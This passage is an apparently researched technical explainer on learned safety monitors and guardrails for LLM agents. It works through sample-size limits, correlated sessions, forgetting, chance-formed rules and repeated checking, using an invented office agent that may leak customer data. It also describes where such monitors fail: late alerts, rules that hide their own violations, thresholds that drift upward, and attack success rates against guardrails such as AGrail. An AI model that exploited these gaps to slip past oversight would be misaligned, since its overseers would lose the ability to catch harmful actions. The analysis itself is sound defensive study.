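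There is a general limit on this growth. Let η be the total error in the probabilities for leaving any one state, and let c be the smallest chance that the agent, from any state in which both outcomes are still possible, settles the outcome within ℓ steps. The error in the long-run risk is then at most

ℓ · η / c

In the example, ℓ is 1, η is 0.001 and c is 0.002, so the limit on the error is 50 percentage points, twice the actual error of 25 points. The factor ℓ/c, here 500, depends on which outcome the company asks about. Its largest value for a chain is the chain's conditioning number, B. To compensate, a learner must estimate the transitions B times more accurately, so the number of visits required grows with the square of B.

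### ProbGuard's sample sizes and its 30 traces

*ProbGuard* analyzes how many traces its chains need for an error of 0.1 at 95% confidence, under two guarantees. The weaker guarantee covers only the property the monitor checks. The stronger one covers every property in CTL, a standard logic for statements about an agent's possible futures, but it requires smoothing and a complete list of the possible transitions.

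| Guarantee | Conditioning number B | Traces required |
|---|---|---|
| The checked property only | Not needed | 185 to 1,016 |
| All properties, household agent | 1.0 to 481 | 530 to about 100,000 |
| All properties, driving | 10 million to 100 million | Impractical |

The two domains differ in how often the state changes. In a household task, the agent mostly moves from one step to the next, such as picking up an object, opening a cupboard, putting the object inside and closing the door. A car's state barely changes from one tenth of a second to the next. In the driving chains, the probability of staying in the same state exceeds 99.9%, and transitions to other states have probabilities below 1 in 100,000. This is the mailbox problem on a much larger scale. With a B of 10 million, the paper's formula requires more than 5 × 10¹⁵ visits to each state. At ten observations per second, collecting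 that many visits to one state would take over 17 million years.

The lower figure of 185 traces matches the simple formula, but the paper doesn't explain why some cases need as many as 1,016. The upper figure for the household agent looks too low. With a B of 481, the paper's formula requires more than 12 million visits to each state, so 100,000 traces would be enough only if they visited every state more than 120 times on average.

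Even a chain that met these requirements might not be accurate enough to determine whether to intervene. In the stove example, the estimated probability of staying safe was 0.86, below the threshold of 0.9, but with a permitted error of 0.1, the true value could be as high as 0.96. For the office agent, an error of 0.1 is ten times the company's tolerance.

The developers say they deliberately used only 30 traces per scenario or task in their experiments. They wanted to find out whether the monitor gives useful warnings, and did not claim to certify the learned chains. With 30 traces, the simple formula allows an estimated probability to be off by as much as 25 percentage points.

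The monitor's good results with so few traces are evidence that rough estimates can be useful when dangerous and safe states differ widely. If the true probability of staying safe is 0.2 in one state and 0.95 in another, even a large error may leave both estimates on the correct side of the threshold. The estimates may still be inaccurate, so a company could not rely on a reported 0.86 to mean an 86% chance of staying safe.

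Thirty traces are weak evidence about rare harms. Without monitoring, 40.63% of the household agent's runs were unsafe, so 30 traces would contain about 12 unsafe outcomes on average. If the rate were 1%, there would be a 74% chance that 30 traces contained none, leaving the chain with no examples of harm to learn from. The 0% false-alarm rate at the lowest driving threshold is also uncertain, because even 30 safe traces without an alarm would be compatible with a true rate of 9.5%.

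The 30 household traces may also hold less information than 30 independent traces would, because the developers ran the LLM at temperature 0. At that setting, the LLM always picks the most likely next token, so repeated runs of the same task may be nearly identical.

### Sessions that are not independent

The formulas for estimating a probability and the risk of an unseen harm assume that sessions are independent. Sessions from the same clerk, prompt or model version tend to resemble each other, so each additional one adds less information than an independent session would.

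In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured this effect for repeated runs of the same task. They gave each question in GAIA, a benchmark of reasoning and tool use, to GPT-4o and GPT-5 with web search 64 times. They calculated the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between questions rather than between runs of the same question. An ICC of 0 means that runs of the same question vary as much as runs of different questions, and an ICC of 1 means that every run of a question gives the same result. The ICC ranged from 0.304 to 0.774, depending on the model and the difficulty of the questions.

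Their formula for the variance of an average implies a simple correction. If N sessions come in groups of m, they are worth about as much as

N / (1 + (m − 1) · ICC)

independent sessions. Suppose 10 clerks produced the office agent's 400 sessions, 40 each. With an ICC of 0.3, the 400 sessions are worth only about 31 independent ones. With an ICC of 0.05, they are worth about 136. Nobody has measured the ICC for clerks and disclosures, so the company would have to estimate it from its own log. That is difficult with 4 disclosures.

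The correction also matters for published results. Dhodapkar and Pishori's 357 SAFETYDRIFT traces came from only 40 tasks. If violations in those tasks were as strongly correlated as correct answers in GAIA, the traces would provide only as much information as 50 to 105 independent ones, and the intervals around SAFETYDRIFT's detection and false-positive rates would be too narrow.

A company that can choose which sessions to collect should therefore cover many different tasks rather than repeat a few. Mustahsan and colleagues compare two ways to divide 400 runs among tasks when differences between tasks account for five times as much variance as differences between runs of the same task. The standard error is 68% lower with 100 tasks and 4 runs of each than with 10 tasks and 40 runs of each.

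If the whole log comes from one version of an LLM, there is only one group, and adding sessions gives no information about how much behaviour differs between versions. The result for a learned maximum has a similar limit, even though it requires only that sessions be exchangeable. If the company learns k from claims clerks and then gives the agent to the sales department, the next session is no longer exchangeable with the logged ones, and the chance of exceeding k may be far above 1/(n + 1).

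### What a larger sample cannot correct

All of these guarantees cover the error from having a limited number of observations, but not the error from a poor choice of states. Suppose the office agent's chain has one state for "outside email drafted" and does not record whether a manager gave approval. Of 10,000 sessions that reach this state, 9,000 have approval and no risk, while 1,000 lack approval and carry a 10% risk. The chain's estimate will be about 1%, and the simple formula correctly limits the error in that average to 1.4 percentage points. But the monitor will also assign a 1% risk to a draft without approval, when the true risk is 10%. *ProbGuard* acknowledges this limit.

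A change in the agent also invalidates the guarantee, so very large samples are hard to use in practice. If the office agent handles 100 sessions a day, the company can collect 299 sessions in three days, but 18,445 sessions take about six months. If the provider replaces the LLM halfway through, half of the logged sessions come from the old agent. Discarding them leaves about 9,200 sessions and raises the error at 95% confidence from 1 to 1.4 percentage points. Keeping them adds an error of unknown size.

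## Updating rules while the agent runs

If the software updates its model after every session, the company does not have to collect six months of data first, and the estimates can adjust to the agent's new behavior when the provider replaces the LLM. But a single disclosure may be chance or the start of a lasting change, and a method that responds quickly to real changes is also more easily misled by chance.

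### One update cycle

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a monitor that learns its model while the agent works. The monitor consists of an event abstractor, an online learner, a model checker and a dashboard. AgentGuardian is a separate system, despite the similar name.

Suppose the invented office agent has opened a customer record and now drafts an email to an outside address without a recorded approval. The event abstractor converts this into a transition from "record open" to "outside draft without approval", and the online learner adds it to its counts. The agent made this transition in 40 of the 400 stored sessions, so its estimated probability rises from 40/400, or 10%, to 41/401, or 10.22%. The model checker then recalculates the risk of disclosure. Since 4 of the 40 earlier drafts led to a disclosure, the risk for a newly opened record is now 41/401 × 4/40, or 1.02%, just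 above the company's tolerance of 1%. The dashboard displays this value, and the software can also raise an alert or respond automatically when a value crosses a set threshold.

If the session then ends without a disclosure, the overall risk falls to 4/401, or 0.998%. One harmless session has moved the estimate above the tolerance and back below it. While the estimate stays this close to the tolerance, the software will keep switching the extra confirmations on and off.

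In the prototype, the agent's code puts each transition in a queue. A background thread updates the model and runs the model checker periodically, not after every event. The agent can keep working during the check, so an alert may come after an email has been sent. If a rule had to stop an email, the agent would need to wait for the check before sending it.

Koohestani illustrates the method with RepairAgent, an LLM agent that fixes software bugs using 14 tools. The states are stages of the work, such as understanding the bug or trying a fix. In this example, the monitor learns that after forming a hypothesis, the agent searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls 25% of the time. The monitor can then estimate the chance of a successful fix and the expected number of steps. A very high expected number of steps suggests that the agent is stuck in a loop.

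The paper offers a proof of concept and does not measure how often the monitor detects failures or raises false alarms. Its stated limits are that developers have to define the states by hand and that repeatedly checking the whole model can require a lot of computation for complex agents.

### Learning the states as well

*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the first limit by learning the states from traces. At each tool call, the software records the tool, its arguments and result, and variables that developers selected, such as the number of files written. A decision tree then sorts these records by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent has written any files, and each end point of the tree becomes a state.

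The software picks the question whose answer best predicts the agent's next tool, measured by information gain, the reduction in entropy (uncertainty, in bits) about that tool. Suppose the office agent's next action is an email in 50 of 100 snapshots, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. Half of the snapshots have a recorded approval, and the next action is an email in 45 of those 50 but in 5 of the others. Asking about the approval reduces the entropy to 0.47 bits, a gain of 0.53, so the tree would probably include that question.

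This criterion needs no safety labels, but it can discard a distinction that matters for safety. If the office agent sends emails equally often with and without approval, the question about approvals has a gain of zero. The tree would then merge approved and unapproved drafts, even though the distinction matters most for an agent that ignores approvals. The paper mentions the alternative of choosing questions by whether the session later breaks a requirement, but this would require labels.

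Both systems model the agent as a Markov decision process (MDP), which extends the Markov chain by letting the agent choose an action in each state. The probabilities of the next state depend on that action. An MDP gives a range of risks because it doesn't specify which actions the agent will choose. Suppose that after its 40 unapproved drafts, the office agent asked for approval 30 times, with no disclosures, and sent the email directly 10 times, with 4 disclosures. The risk is 0% if the agent always asks and 40% if it always sends. The Markov chain's 10% reflects the agent's past mix of the two actions.

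Koohestani and colleagues suggest warning when the minimum probability of failure exceeds a threshold. In the office example the minimum is 0%, so the monitor would never warn. Using the maximum would be more cautious for a safety rule.

Their software also looks for unusual sessions. It multiplies the probabilities of all the transitions in a session and flags the session if the logarithm of the product is far below the average for earlier sessions. The developers do not smooth the counts, so a single transition missing from the log makes the product zero. The calculation also leaves out how likely the agent was to choose each tool, so a session with 50 emails could look normal if each email had its usual result.

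The developers tested the software on 1,000 normal traces of random file operations and 1,000 traces with planted anomalies, such as extreme lengths or an unbalanced ratio of reading to writing. The software detected both of these kinds but raised many false alarms about the ratio. The paper gives no rates, so the test shows only that the software runs and can find some planted anomalies. The developers think some states are too broad and plan to split those that produce misleading results, but have not yet built this. For now, the software periodically rebuilds the model to include newer traces.

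### Counts, priors and forgetting

The simplest update method is the cumulative count. After n sessions with d disclosures, the estimate is d/n. The software doesn't need to store the old sessions, because it can calculate the new estimate from the old one:

p_new = p_old + (x − p_old) / (n + 1)

Here x is 1 if the new session ended in a disclosure and 0 otherwise. After 4 disclosures in 400 sessions, another disclosure raises the estimate from 1% to 5/401, or 1.25%. The estimate returns to 1% after 99 more sessions without a disclosure. A batch calculation on the same sessions gives the same result, whatever their order.

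Cumulative counts are unstable at the beginning. If the first session ends in a disclosure, the estimated risk is 100%. A Bayesian prior reduces this problem by adding imaginary earlier observations. If experts expect a risk of p₀ and give this expectation the weight of c sessions, the estimate after n real sessions is

p = (c · p₀ + d) / (c + n)

With p₀ = 1% and c = 100, the calculation starts with one imaginary disclosure in 100 imaginary sessions. A disclosure in the first real session then raises the estimate to 2/101, or 1.98%. ProbGuard's smoothing works the same way, with α imaginary observations of every possible transition. However, a poor prior can keep the estimate wrong for many sessions. If the true risk is 5% and the first 100 real sessions contain 5 disclosures, the estimate is still 6/200, or 3%. A company may also wait to enforce a new rule until it has enough real observations.

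Neither method handles change well, because both give a session from last year as much weight as one from today. If the risk rises after 400 sessions, an estimate based on cumulative counts takes another 400 to move halfway to the new value, and if it rises after 4,000, the estimate takes another 4,000.

A sliding window solves this by using only the most recent sessions. If the last 200 sessions contain 2 disclosures, the estimate is 1%. A new disclosure raises it to 1.5% if the session leaving the window had none. Later, when one of the old disclosures leaves the window, the estimate falls back to 1%, even though the agent's behavior has not changed.

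Exponential weights give a smoother result. Every new session multiplies the weight of all earlier sessions by a number λ slightly below 1. After a long run, the update is

p_new = λ · p_old + (1 − λ) · x

With λ = 0.99, a disclosure raises an estimate from 1% to 1.99%, and 69 sessions without another disclosure bring it back below 1%. The half-life, the number of sessions it takes for a session's weight to halve, is also about 69, because ln 0.5 / ln 0.99 = 68.97.

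The weights also determine how much the estimate varies by chance. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted sessions whose average would vary as much. It equals the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, which for a long record simplifies to

n_eff = (1 + λ) / (1 − λ)

For λ = 0.99, this is 1.99/0.01 = 199 sessions, and it stays at 199 even after a million sessions.

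Suppose the true risk is 1% for the first 400 sessions and 5% afterwards. The table shows each method's average estimate after the change and its standard deviation (the typical chance error) just before the change. The Bayesian prior is the one above, with 100 imaginary sessions at 1%.

| Method | Chance error before the change | 69 sessions after | 200 sessions after | 400 sessions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
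| Cumulative count | 0.5 points | 1.6% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Bayesian prior | 0.4 points | 1.5% | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| Window of 200 sessions | 0.7 points | 2.4% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Exponential weights, λ = 0.99 | 0.7 points | 3.0% | 4.5% | 4.9% |

The two forgetting methods adapt much faster, but their chance error of 0.7 percentage points is too large for a tolerance of 1%. Reducing it to 0.1 points would require an effective sample of 9,900 sessions, which means a λ of about 0.9998 and a half-life of about 3,430 sessions. At 100 sessions a day, the estimate would take about five weeks to move halfway to a new value.

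### Late reports and prevented harm

Forgetting works better for the limit k than for the risk p, because the software can count the emails as soon as the session ends, while people may report a disclosure much later. The software can correct the old session's label, but under exponential weighting that session has little weight by then. At 100 sessions a day and λ = 0.99, a disclosure raises the estimate by about one percentage point if reported immediately, but by less than 0.001 percentage points if reported a week later. The company could wait a few weeks before counting each session, but it would then notice changes a few weeks late.

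The confirmations that a high p triggers also distort the estimate. They should prevent most disclosures, so the software records these sessions as safe, and p falls. If a disclosure has raised the estimate to 1.99% and the confirmations prevent all later disclosures, the confirmations stop after 69 sessions, even if the agent is as careless as before. To avoid this, the log should record what the agent tried to send and whether anyone rejected it. The software can then count a rejected email with customer data as a disclosure that the agent would have made.

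### Models updated at run time in software engineering

Software engineers worked on this problem before LLM agents existed. *Model Evolution by Run-Time Parameter Adaptation* (Epifani, Ghezzi and colleagues, 2009) notes that the estimates in a model made during design are seldom correct and may change later. It proposes keeping the model in use after deployment and updating its parameters with a Bayesian estimator, using data from the running system. If the updated model shows or predicts that a requirement is violated, the system can reconfigure itself. The paper applies the method to a Markov chain of several connected web services and tests it in numerical simulations.

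In *Using Observation Ageing to Improve Markovian Model Learning in QoS Engineering*, Calinescu, Johnson and Rafiq (2011) added exponential forgetting to a Bayesian update of this kind. Their example was a scientific workflow that calls 18 web services and must succeed at least 95% of the time. To meet that target with the other services held fixed, one service had to succeed in at least 99.1% of calls. They simulated 30,000 seconds with about one call per second and temporarily lowered that service's success rate to 99%.

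Without forgetting, the monitor was slow to detect the drop when it came after a long good period, and the recovery when it came after a long bad one. It never detected a short drop. With forgetting, it detected all the drops, and the delay hardly depended on when they began. However, the estimate oscillated if the monitor forgot too fast.

These results look better than a single monitored service would be likely to get, because each curve averages 100 simulations. The forgetting rate corresponds to an effective sample of about 2,000 calls, which gives a chance error of about 0.22 percentage points. The drop was only 0.1 or 0.2 points, depending on which of the paper's two figures for the normal success rate is used (99.1% or 99.2%). Averaging 100 runs reduces the chance error to about 0.02 points, which makes the drop easy to see. In a single run, chance alone would often have moved the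 estimate across the limit. The experiment gives good evidence that forgetting shortens the average delay, but it doesn't show that one service's monitor could reliably detect so small a change.

*Lightweight adaptive filtering for efficient learning and updating of probabilistic models* (2015) addresses this conflict between adapting quickly and resisting noise. A filter corrects the old estimate by a fraction of its difference from the new observation. In exponential weighting, this fraction is always 1 − λ, while an adaptive filter can change it as data arrive. The paper claims that its method adapts quickly and is robust to noise while using very little computation, and supports this with a mathematical analysis and an experimental comparison with other methods.

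### Ranges that follow new data

All these methods give a single value. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, instead update a range for each transition probability, using the same kind of averaging as Skurka and colleagues' range-based monitor. "Anytime" means that a user can stop learning at any point and calculate the best course of action for the worst case within the current ranges.

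Each range has two weights, expressed as numbers of earlier observations, and the method uses the lower one when new data conflict with the range. Suppose the range for a disclosure after an unapproved draft is 5% to 15%, with weights of 20 and 100. The next 20 drafts bring 8 disclosures, or 40%. Because this is outside the range, the method uses the weight of 20:

lower bound = (20 × 0.05 + 8) / (20 + 20) = 22.5%

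upper bound = (20 × 0.15 + 8) / (20 + 20) = 27.5%

With the weight of 100, the new range would have been only 10.8% to 19.2%. Even the faster update gives a range that excludes 40%, so the range is not a reliable guarantee just after a change, though more data would correct it.

The weights increase with every observation, so after many observations even conflicting data barely move the range. Suilen and colleagues therefore set a maximum weight for changing environments. If the software updates after every session, a maximum of 99 gives each bound the same formula as λ = 0.99.

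With the maximum weight, the range in a state with two possible outcomes becomes 1% narrower with every session. After 400 sessions, a range that began at 0% to 100% is less than 2 percentage points wide, although the chance error for a true risk of 10% is still about 2 points in either direction. A narrow range is therefore not proof that the estimate is accurate.

The researchers compared their method with three others in six simulated environments, including a slippery grid with traps and an aircraft avoiding a collision, and repeated each experiment 100 times. They measured how well the actions chosen from each learned model worked in the true environment. In a chain of 30 states, where a wrong action often sends the agent back to the start, their method chose badly after about 5 attempts because its early estimates were poor, but it recovered within about 100. UCRL2, a reinforcement-learning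 algorithm that also uses ranges, chose badly after about 1,000 attempts and recovered only after 100,000. Single-value estimates were especially likely to overstate how well the chosen actions would work. The ranges usually gave cautious estimates.

The researchers then swapped the probabilities in the 30-state chain after 100 to 100,000 attempts, so that the best action became the worst. Only their method found the best actions both before and after the change, and it adapted faster with a lower maximum weight. They left out ranges calculated with the sample-size formula, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²), because its guarantee is meaningless once the probabilities change.

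This success depended partly on trying actions at random, especially in the chain. A robot in a simulator can do that, but an office agent learning this way might send customer data to strangers. The method also assumes that people know every possible transition in advance, so a new tool would require a new model.

### The cost of checking again

Updating a count takes almost no time. In the method of Calinescu and colleagues, the software needs only two running sums and the time of the last observation, however long the record is. Recalculating the risk can take much longer, because a change in one probability can affect every state from which the agent can reach that transition. ProbGuard avoids this recalculation because its chain is fixed.

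One remedy is to recalculate less often. Suilen and colleagues do so only when the number of observations of some action or transition has doubled. For a single count, this means 14 calculations in the first 10,000 observations. But the gaps keep growing, with no calculation between 8,192 and 16,384 observations, so a monitor that followed this schedule could miss a change for a long time.

Another option is to turn the requirement into a limit on one parameter. Calinescu and colleagues used a model checker in advance to find that their service had to succeed in 99.1% of calls, so they could compare each new estimate with that number. In the office example, 10% of sessions reach an unapproved draft, and the company tolerates an overall risk of 1%. The risk after such a draft may therefore be at most 10%, which the software can check with a single comparison. This limit is valid only while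 the other probabilities stay the same. If the share of sessions with an unapproved draft doubles to 20%, the software has to recalculate the limit, which falls to 5%.

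## False rules formed from the first observations

Software that updates its rules after every session can have a rule in force on the agent's first day. Suppose the first five sessions of the invented office agent send 1, 2, 0, 2 and 1 external emails. The largest count is two, so the software sets k = 2 and pauses the next session that tries to send a third email, even if that session is legitimate. If 20% of legitimate sessions send more than two emails, the first five have a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of including none of them. Waiting for the 59 sessions needed for a dependable maximum would avoid most of these false limits, but the agent would work without the rule until then.

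### Patterns that hold by chance

The problem grows when software tests many candidate rules at once. Suppose it tests 1,000 rules about the order of actions, such as "The agent searches the mailbox before it opens a customer record". All 1,000 are false because legitimate sessions need not follow them, but each holds by chance in half of all sessions. The probability that a given rule holds in five independent sessions is 1/2⁵, so about 31 of the 1,000 are expected to hold in all five. After 20 sessions, the expected number is about 0.001.

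False rules with rarer exceptions last much longer:

| Share of sessions in which each false rule holds | Survivors after 5 sessions | After 20 sessions | After 60 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31 | 0.001 | Practically 0 |
| 90% | 590 | 122 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 951 | 818 | 547 |

The chance that a surviving rule is true also depends on how many of the candidates were true. With 10 true rules and 1,000 false ones that each hold in half of sessions, 24% of the surviving rules are true after five sessions and 91% after ten.

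*Quickly Detecting Relevant Program Invariants* (Ernst, Czeisler and colleagues, 2000) describes how Daikon, a tool that looks for rules in conventional programs, filters out chance patterns. Daikon runs a program on test inputs, records the values of its variables at certain points and checks them against a fixed list of candidate rules, for example that a variable is never zero. It discards a candidate at the first counterexample. For each remaining candidate, it calculates the probability that random values would show the same pattern, and it reports the rule only if this probability is below a limit set by the user.

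In one example, x and y both lie between 0 and 10, and they differ in every recorded pair. Daikon should not report that x never equals y after three pairs, but it should after 10,000. If the values are whole numbers from 1 to 9, all equally likely, a random pair differs with probability 8/9, so three pairs all differ 70% of the time. It takes 26 pairs to bring that chance below 5%.

On a set of small textbook programs, Daikon checked 275,162 candidate rules. Counterexamples eliminated all but 2,708, and the chance test removed 1,983 of those (73%) because they had too little evidence behind them.

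The test can accept extra rules if it counts repeated readings of an unchanged value as new evidence. One of the programs adds up the numbers in an array, and over 100 runs it reached the start of its loop 986 times. The array never changed inside the loop, but the repeated readings were enough for three extra rules to pass the test. Ernst and colleagues therefore count a reading only if the program has assigned the variable since the previous one. Similarly, an approval that the office agent reads ten times in a session should count once.

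When there are many candidate rules, testing each one separately still lets some false ones through. With a limit of 1%, an ordering rule in the office example passes after seven sessions without an exception, because 1/2⁷ is 0.8%. About 8 of the 1,000 false rules would pass. To expect fewer than 0.05 false rules in total, the company has to set the limit for each rule at 0.05 divided by the number of candidates, which raises the requirement to 15 sessions. Ernst and colleagues add that passing the test does not show that a rule is true in practice, since the test inputs may not represent real use.

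### Rules that remove the evidence against them

More sessions correct a false rule only if they can contain exceptions to it. Suppose the company has the software block the third email outright instead of asking the clerk. No session can then send more than two emails, so 500 logged sessions would all be consistent with k = 2 even if the rule were false. Recording blocked attempts helps only partly, because an LLM that gets an error message at the third email may start planning for two, and clerks may stop giving the agent tasks that need more.

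Two older debugging tools avoid this problem by reporting violations and letting the program continue. *Tracking Down Software Bugs Using Automatic Anomaly Detection* (Hangal and Lam, 2002) describes DIDUCE, which starts with the strictest possible rule, that an expression in a Java program will always have its first value. When a different value appears, DIDUCE reports it and relaxes the rule to include it. DIDUCE tracks which binary digits of the value have varied, so a relaxed rule usually accepts more values than have occurred.

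Strict early rules produce many exceptions, so DIDUCE ranks the exceptions by how much each one lowers the rule's confidence. A rule's confidence is the number of observations divided by the number of values the rule accepts. Suppose DIDUCE tracked the office agent's email counts for 100 sessions with one or two emails each. Two binary digits have varied, so the rule accepts the four values from 0 to 3, and its confidence is 100/4 = 25. A session with five emails changes a third digit, so the rule now accepts 0 to 7, and its confidence falls to 101/8, or about 12.6. If the same exception came after only five sessions, it would lower the confidence from 1.25 to 0.75 and rank far lower.

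In a simulator of computer memory, DIDUCE found two previously unknown bugs and helped to find the causes of three more. One of the unknown bugs involved a status value that the code did not handle. The value first appeared more than five hours into the run, and the drop in confidence was over a million, the largest of that run. But the ranking gives little weight to early events. DIDUCE also reported that the simulated time had once moved backwards, which was a real bug, but the developers overlooked the report because it came near the start.

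Relaxing a rule automatically would be dangerous if the rule is a requirement. DIDUCE warns about a new value only once. If the office agent sent a customer file without approval, a monitor that worked this way would report the first case and accept all later ones.

*Online Inference and Enforcement of Temporal Properties* (Gabel and Su, 2010) describes OCD, a tool that requires more evidence before a rule can raise an alarm. OCD learns rules about the order of calls in Java programs, for example that "lock" and "unlock" must alternate. It tries nine simple patterns on pairs of calls that occur close together and counts how often each pattern holds and fails. Every rule starts in a "learning" state. It becomes "enforcing" once it has held often enough, in a high enough share of cases, and at enough different places in the program that the evidence cannot all come from one busy loop. If a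 rule fails too often, it becomes "dead" and OCD drops it.

OCD enforces a rule by reporting exceptions rather than blocking the call, so exceptions still count as evidence against the rule. It also stores exceptions that occur while a rule is in the learning state and reports them if the rule matures. Reporting these earlier exceptions addresses the weakness that made DIDUCE's users miss the backwards clock.

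Gabel and Su ran OCD on 11 well-tested programs. For calls to Java's standard library, it evaluated 8,264 candidate rules, enforced 230 and reported three anomalies. They argue that useless rules do little harm because a developer sees a rule only when something breaks it. That is reasonable for a debugging tool, but if rules block actions, a false rule interrupts legitimate work the first time that work breaks it.

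OCD also learned a false rule from early data. On the full version of Eclipse, a programming environment, it produced ten reports, three of which were false alarms. One came from a pattern in Eclipse's start-up code that OCD had learned as a general rule. Gabel and Su thought that with more input, OCD would probably have stopped enforcing the rule. The office agent could have the same problem if its first week were mostly training exercises.

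Gabel and Su could not find thresholds that suited every program. Values that produced a few reports on one program produced thousands on another, so OCD adjusts its thresholds to aim for about ten reports. This would be a poor target for a safety monitor, because if an agent broke many valid rules, the monitor would raise its thresholds and hide most of the violations.

### Rules that an LLM writes during use

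The older tools choose from fixed lists of patterns, while an LLM can write a rule about almost anything, even after a single case. *AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses two copies of an LLM to write and revise safety checks while an agent works. Before each action, one copy, the Analyzer, retrieves the checks stored for similar actions, revises or merges them, and adds new ones. The other, the Executor, deletes any that it classifies as redundant, wrong or an obstacle to legitimate work, carries out the rest and stores the result. Before the agent moves a file, for example, a check may use a tool to find out whether the move would overwrite another file.

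With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AGrail stopped every attack by hidden instructions in a test with agents that operate a computer. At most 5% of the other two kinds of attack succeeded, and AGrail blocked 4.4% of harmless actions. One attack on web agents succeeded 17% of the time. However, AGrail relies on the LLM's judgement to keep or delete a check, without counting how often the check was right. A single misjudged action can therefore change the stored checks, and two copies of the same LLM are likely to make similar mistakes.

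*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) uses reports from people instead, and a broad rule has no effect until enough evidence supports it. LiSA improves a guardrail, an LLM that allows or refuses each proposed action, without changing the LLM itself. Users report some of the guardrail's mistakes along with the decision they think is right, and these reports may be rare or wrong.

At the end of each day, a larger LLM turns the new reports into at most three broad rules. For example, one rule is that even people in confidential roles may share public information. Each rule comes with a recommendation to allow or refuse. The software merges rules with similar meanings and adds up the evidence for them.

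A broad rule may cover similar cases that need opposite decisions. For example, colleagues may share details for routine coordination, but not a client's insurance information that the recipient doesn't need to know. LiSA therefore also groups similar cases and, when a group contains both decisions, writes narrower local rules for each.

When the agent proposes an action, the software retrieves up to two broad and two local rules for similar cases. It adds the local rules directly to the guardrail's prompt, with their counts for and against, to warn that the decision is close. It adds broad rules only if they pass a confidence gate. If no rule remains, the guardrail decides as it did before.

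### How much evidence the gate requires

For each broad rule, LiSA counts the cases that support it, s, and those that contradict it, c. Its prior treats every accuracy between 0% and 100% as equally likely, so after the observations the rule's accuracy has a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution. The confidence is the 5% point of this distribution, which the accuracy exceeds with 95% probability. LiSA uses the rule only if the confidence is at least 0.55.

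For a rule without contradictions, the confidence is

0.05^(1/(s + 1))

A rule with one supporting observation has a confidence of 0.22, even though its observed accuracy is 100%. Four supporting observations raise the confidence to 0.549, just below the gate, and a fifth raises it to 0.607, which passes. If one observation contradicts the rule, it needs seven supporting observations to pass.

The gate keeps out one-off rules, but its threshold of 0.55 is fairly low. The formal result in Kim and colleagues' paper shows only that the expected error of a released rule is at most 50%. With a threshold of 0.9, a rule would need 28 supporting observations and no contradictions. With 0.99, it would need 298.

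A new rule's first support count is also easily inflated. Mistakes are grouped by the day they were reported, and the rule gets one support for every report in its group that recommends the same decision, whatever the report is about. If five users each complain on the same day that the guardrail should have refused something, a new rule for refusing passes the gate immediately, even if the five cases have nothing else in common.

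### LiSA's results

Kim and colleagues simulated daily use with three benchmarks. PrivacyLens+ and ConFaide+ test whether sharing information is appropriate in a given situation, and AgentHarm tests for harmful agent behaviour. The guardrail judged 50 cases a day for ten days on the privacy benchmarks and 60 a day for five days on AgentHarm. After each day, every method received the correct decision for the cases it had got wrong. The researchers then measured performance on separate cases, 500 for each privacy benchmark and 116 for AgentHarm.

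The researchers compared LiSA with the fixed guardrail, with AGrail and with two memory systems from other research, Synapse and ReasoningBank. Synapse retrieves similar past cases. The tested version of ReasoningBank writes broad rules but has neither local rules nor a gate. To test noisy feedback, the researchers randomly reversed 10% or 20% of the reported decisions. The table shows the average macro-F1 score on the last day, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the guardrail. Macro-F1 combines missed cases and false alarms for both decisions, and a perfect guardrail scores 1.

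| Method | No wrong reports | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | Share of the gain over the fixed guardrail that remains at 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed guardrail | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 | Not applicable |
| AGrail | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.832 | 36% |
| Synapse | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 | 62% |
| ReasoningBank | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 | 33% |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 | 69% |

Broad rules help a lot when the reports are right, but they also spread mistakes to many later cases. ReasoningBank was second-best with correct reports but fell below Synapse when 20% were wrong. At that noise level, LiSA kept the largest share of its gain over the fixed guardrail. A competing team adapted AGrail to a task that Luo and colleagues did not design it for, so the resulting scores are better evidence about learning from sparse reports than about AGrail in general.

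The researchers also tested LiSA with parts removed. With correct reports, the score fell from 0.962 to 0.931 without local rules, but only to 0.959 without the gate, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated runs. When 20% of the reports were wrong, the gate made a large difference, raising the score from 0.854, about the same as ReasoningBank's, to 0.917. A gate that used only observed accuracy, and so trusted a rule after one support, reached 0.883.

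These experiments are good evidence that waiting for several supporting reports protects against random errors, but real errors are often not random. A clerk who misunderstands the privacy policy may send the same wrong report five times, which is enough to pass the gate. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real reports may be delayed, correlated or systematically wrong.

The simulation also reports every mistake. In an office, a clerk notices when the guardrail blocks an email, but may never learn that it allowed a leak. Real reports would therefore tend to support permissive rules. LiSA can apply a higher threshold to those rules, but the experiments did not show how well this works, because most rules that survived soon reached high confidence anyway. The formal result also does not cover the feedback loop in which released rules influence which evidence arrives next.

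### Checking after every session

A company that updates its rules continuously will also want to check continuously whether a new rule has enough support. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value if the company calculates it once, after a number of sessions fixed in advance. If the software recalculates the interval after every session and activates a rule the first time the result looks good enough, each check adds another chance of error. For normally distributed data, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is about 14% after 5 checks and 37% after 100, and it approaches 100% as the number of checks grows.

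Checking a rule repeatedly makes LiSA's gate more likely to release a bad one, even over a few cases. If a rule is right in only half of the cases it covers, a single check after 14 cases has a 2.9% chance of releasing it. Checking after every case raises the chance of a release at some point in those 14 to 7.1%. In a Bayesian analysis, the posterior distribution is valid at every check only if the prior is right, and repeated checks still let bad rules through more often.

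A confidence sequence solves this problem. It consists of one interval per session, and all the intervals together contain the true value with 95% probability, however long the company continues. One simple way to construct it is to give the check after session n an error allowance of

0.05 / (n(n + 1))

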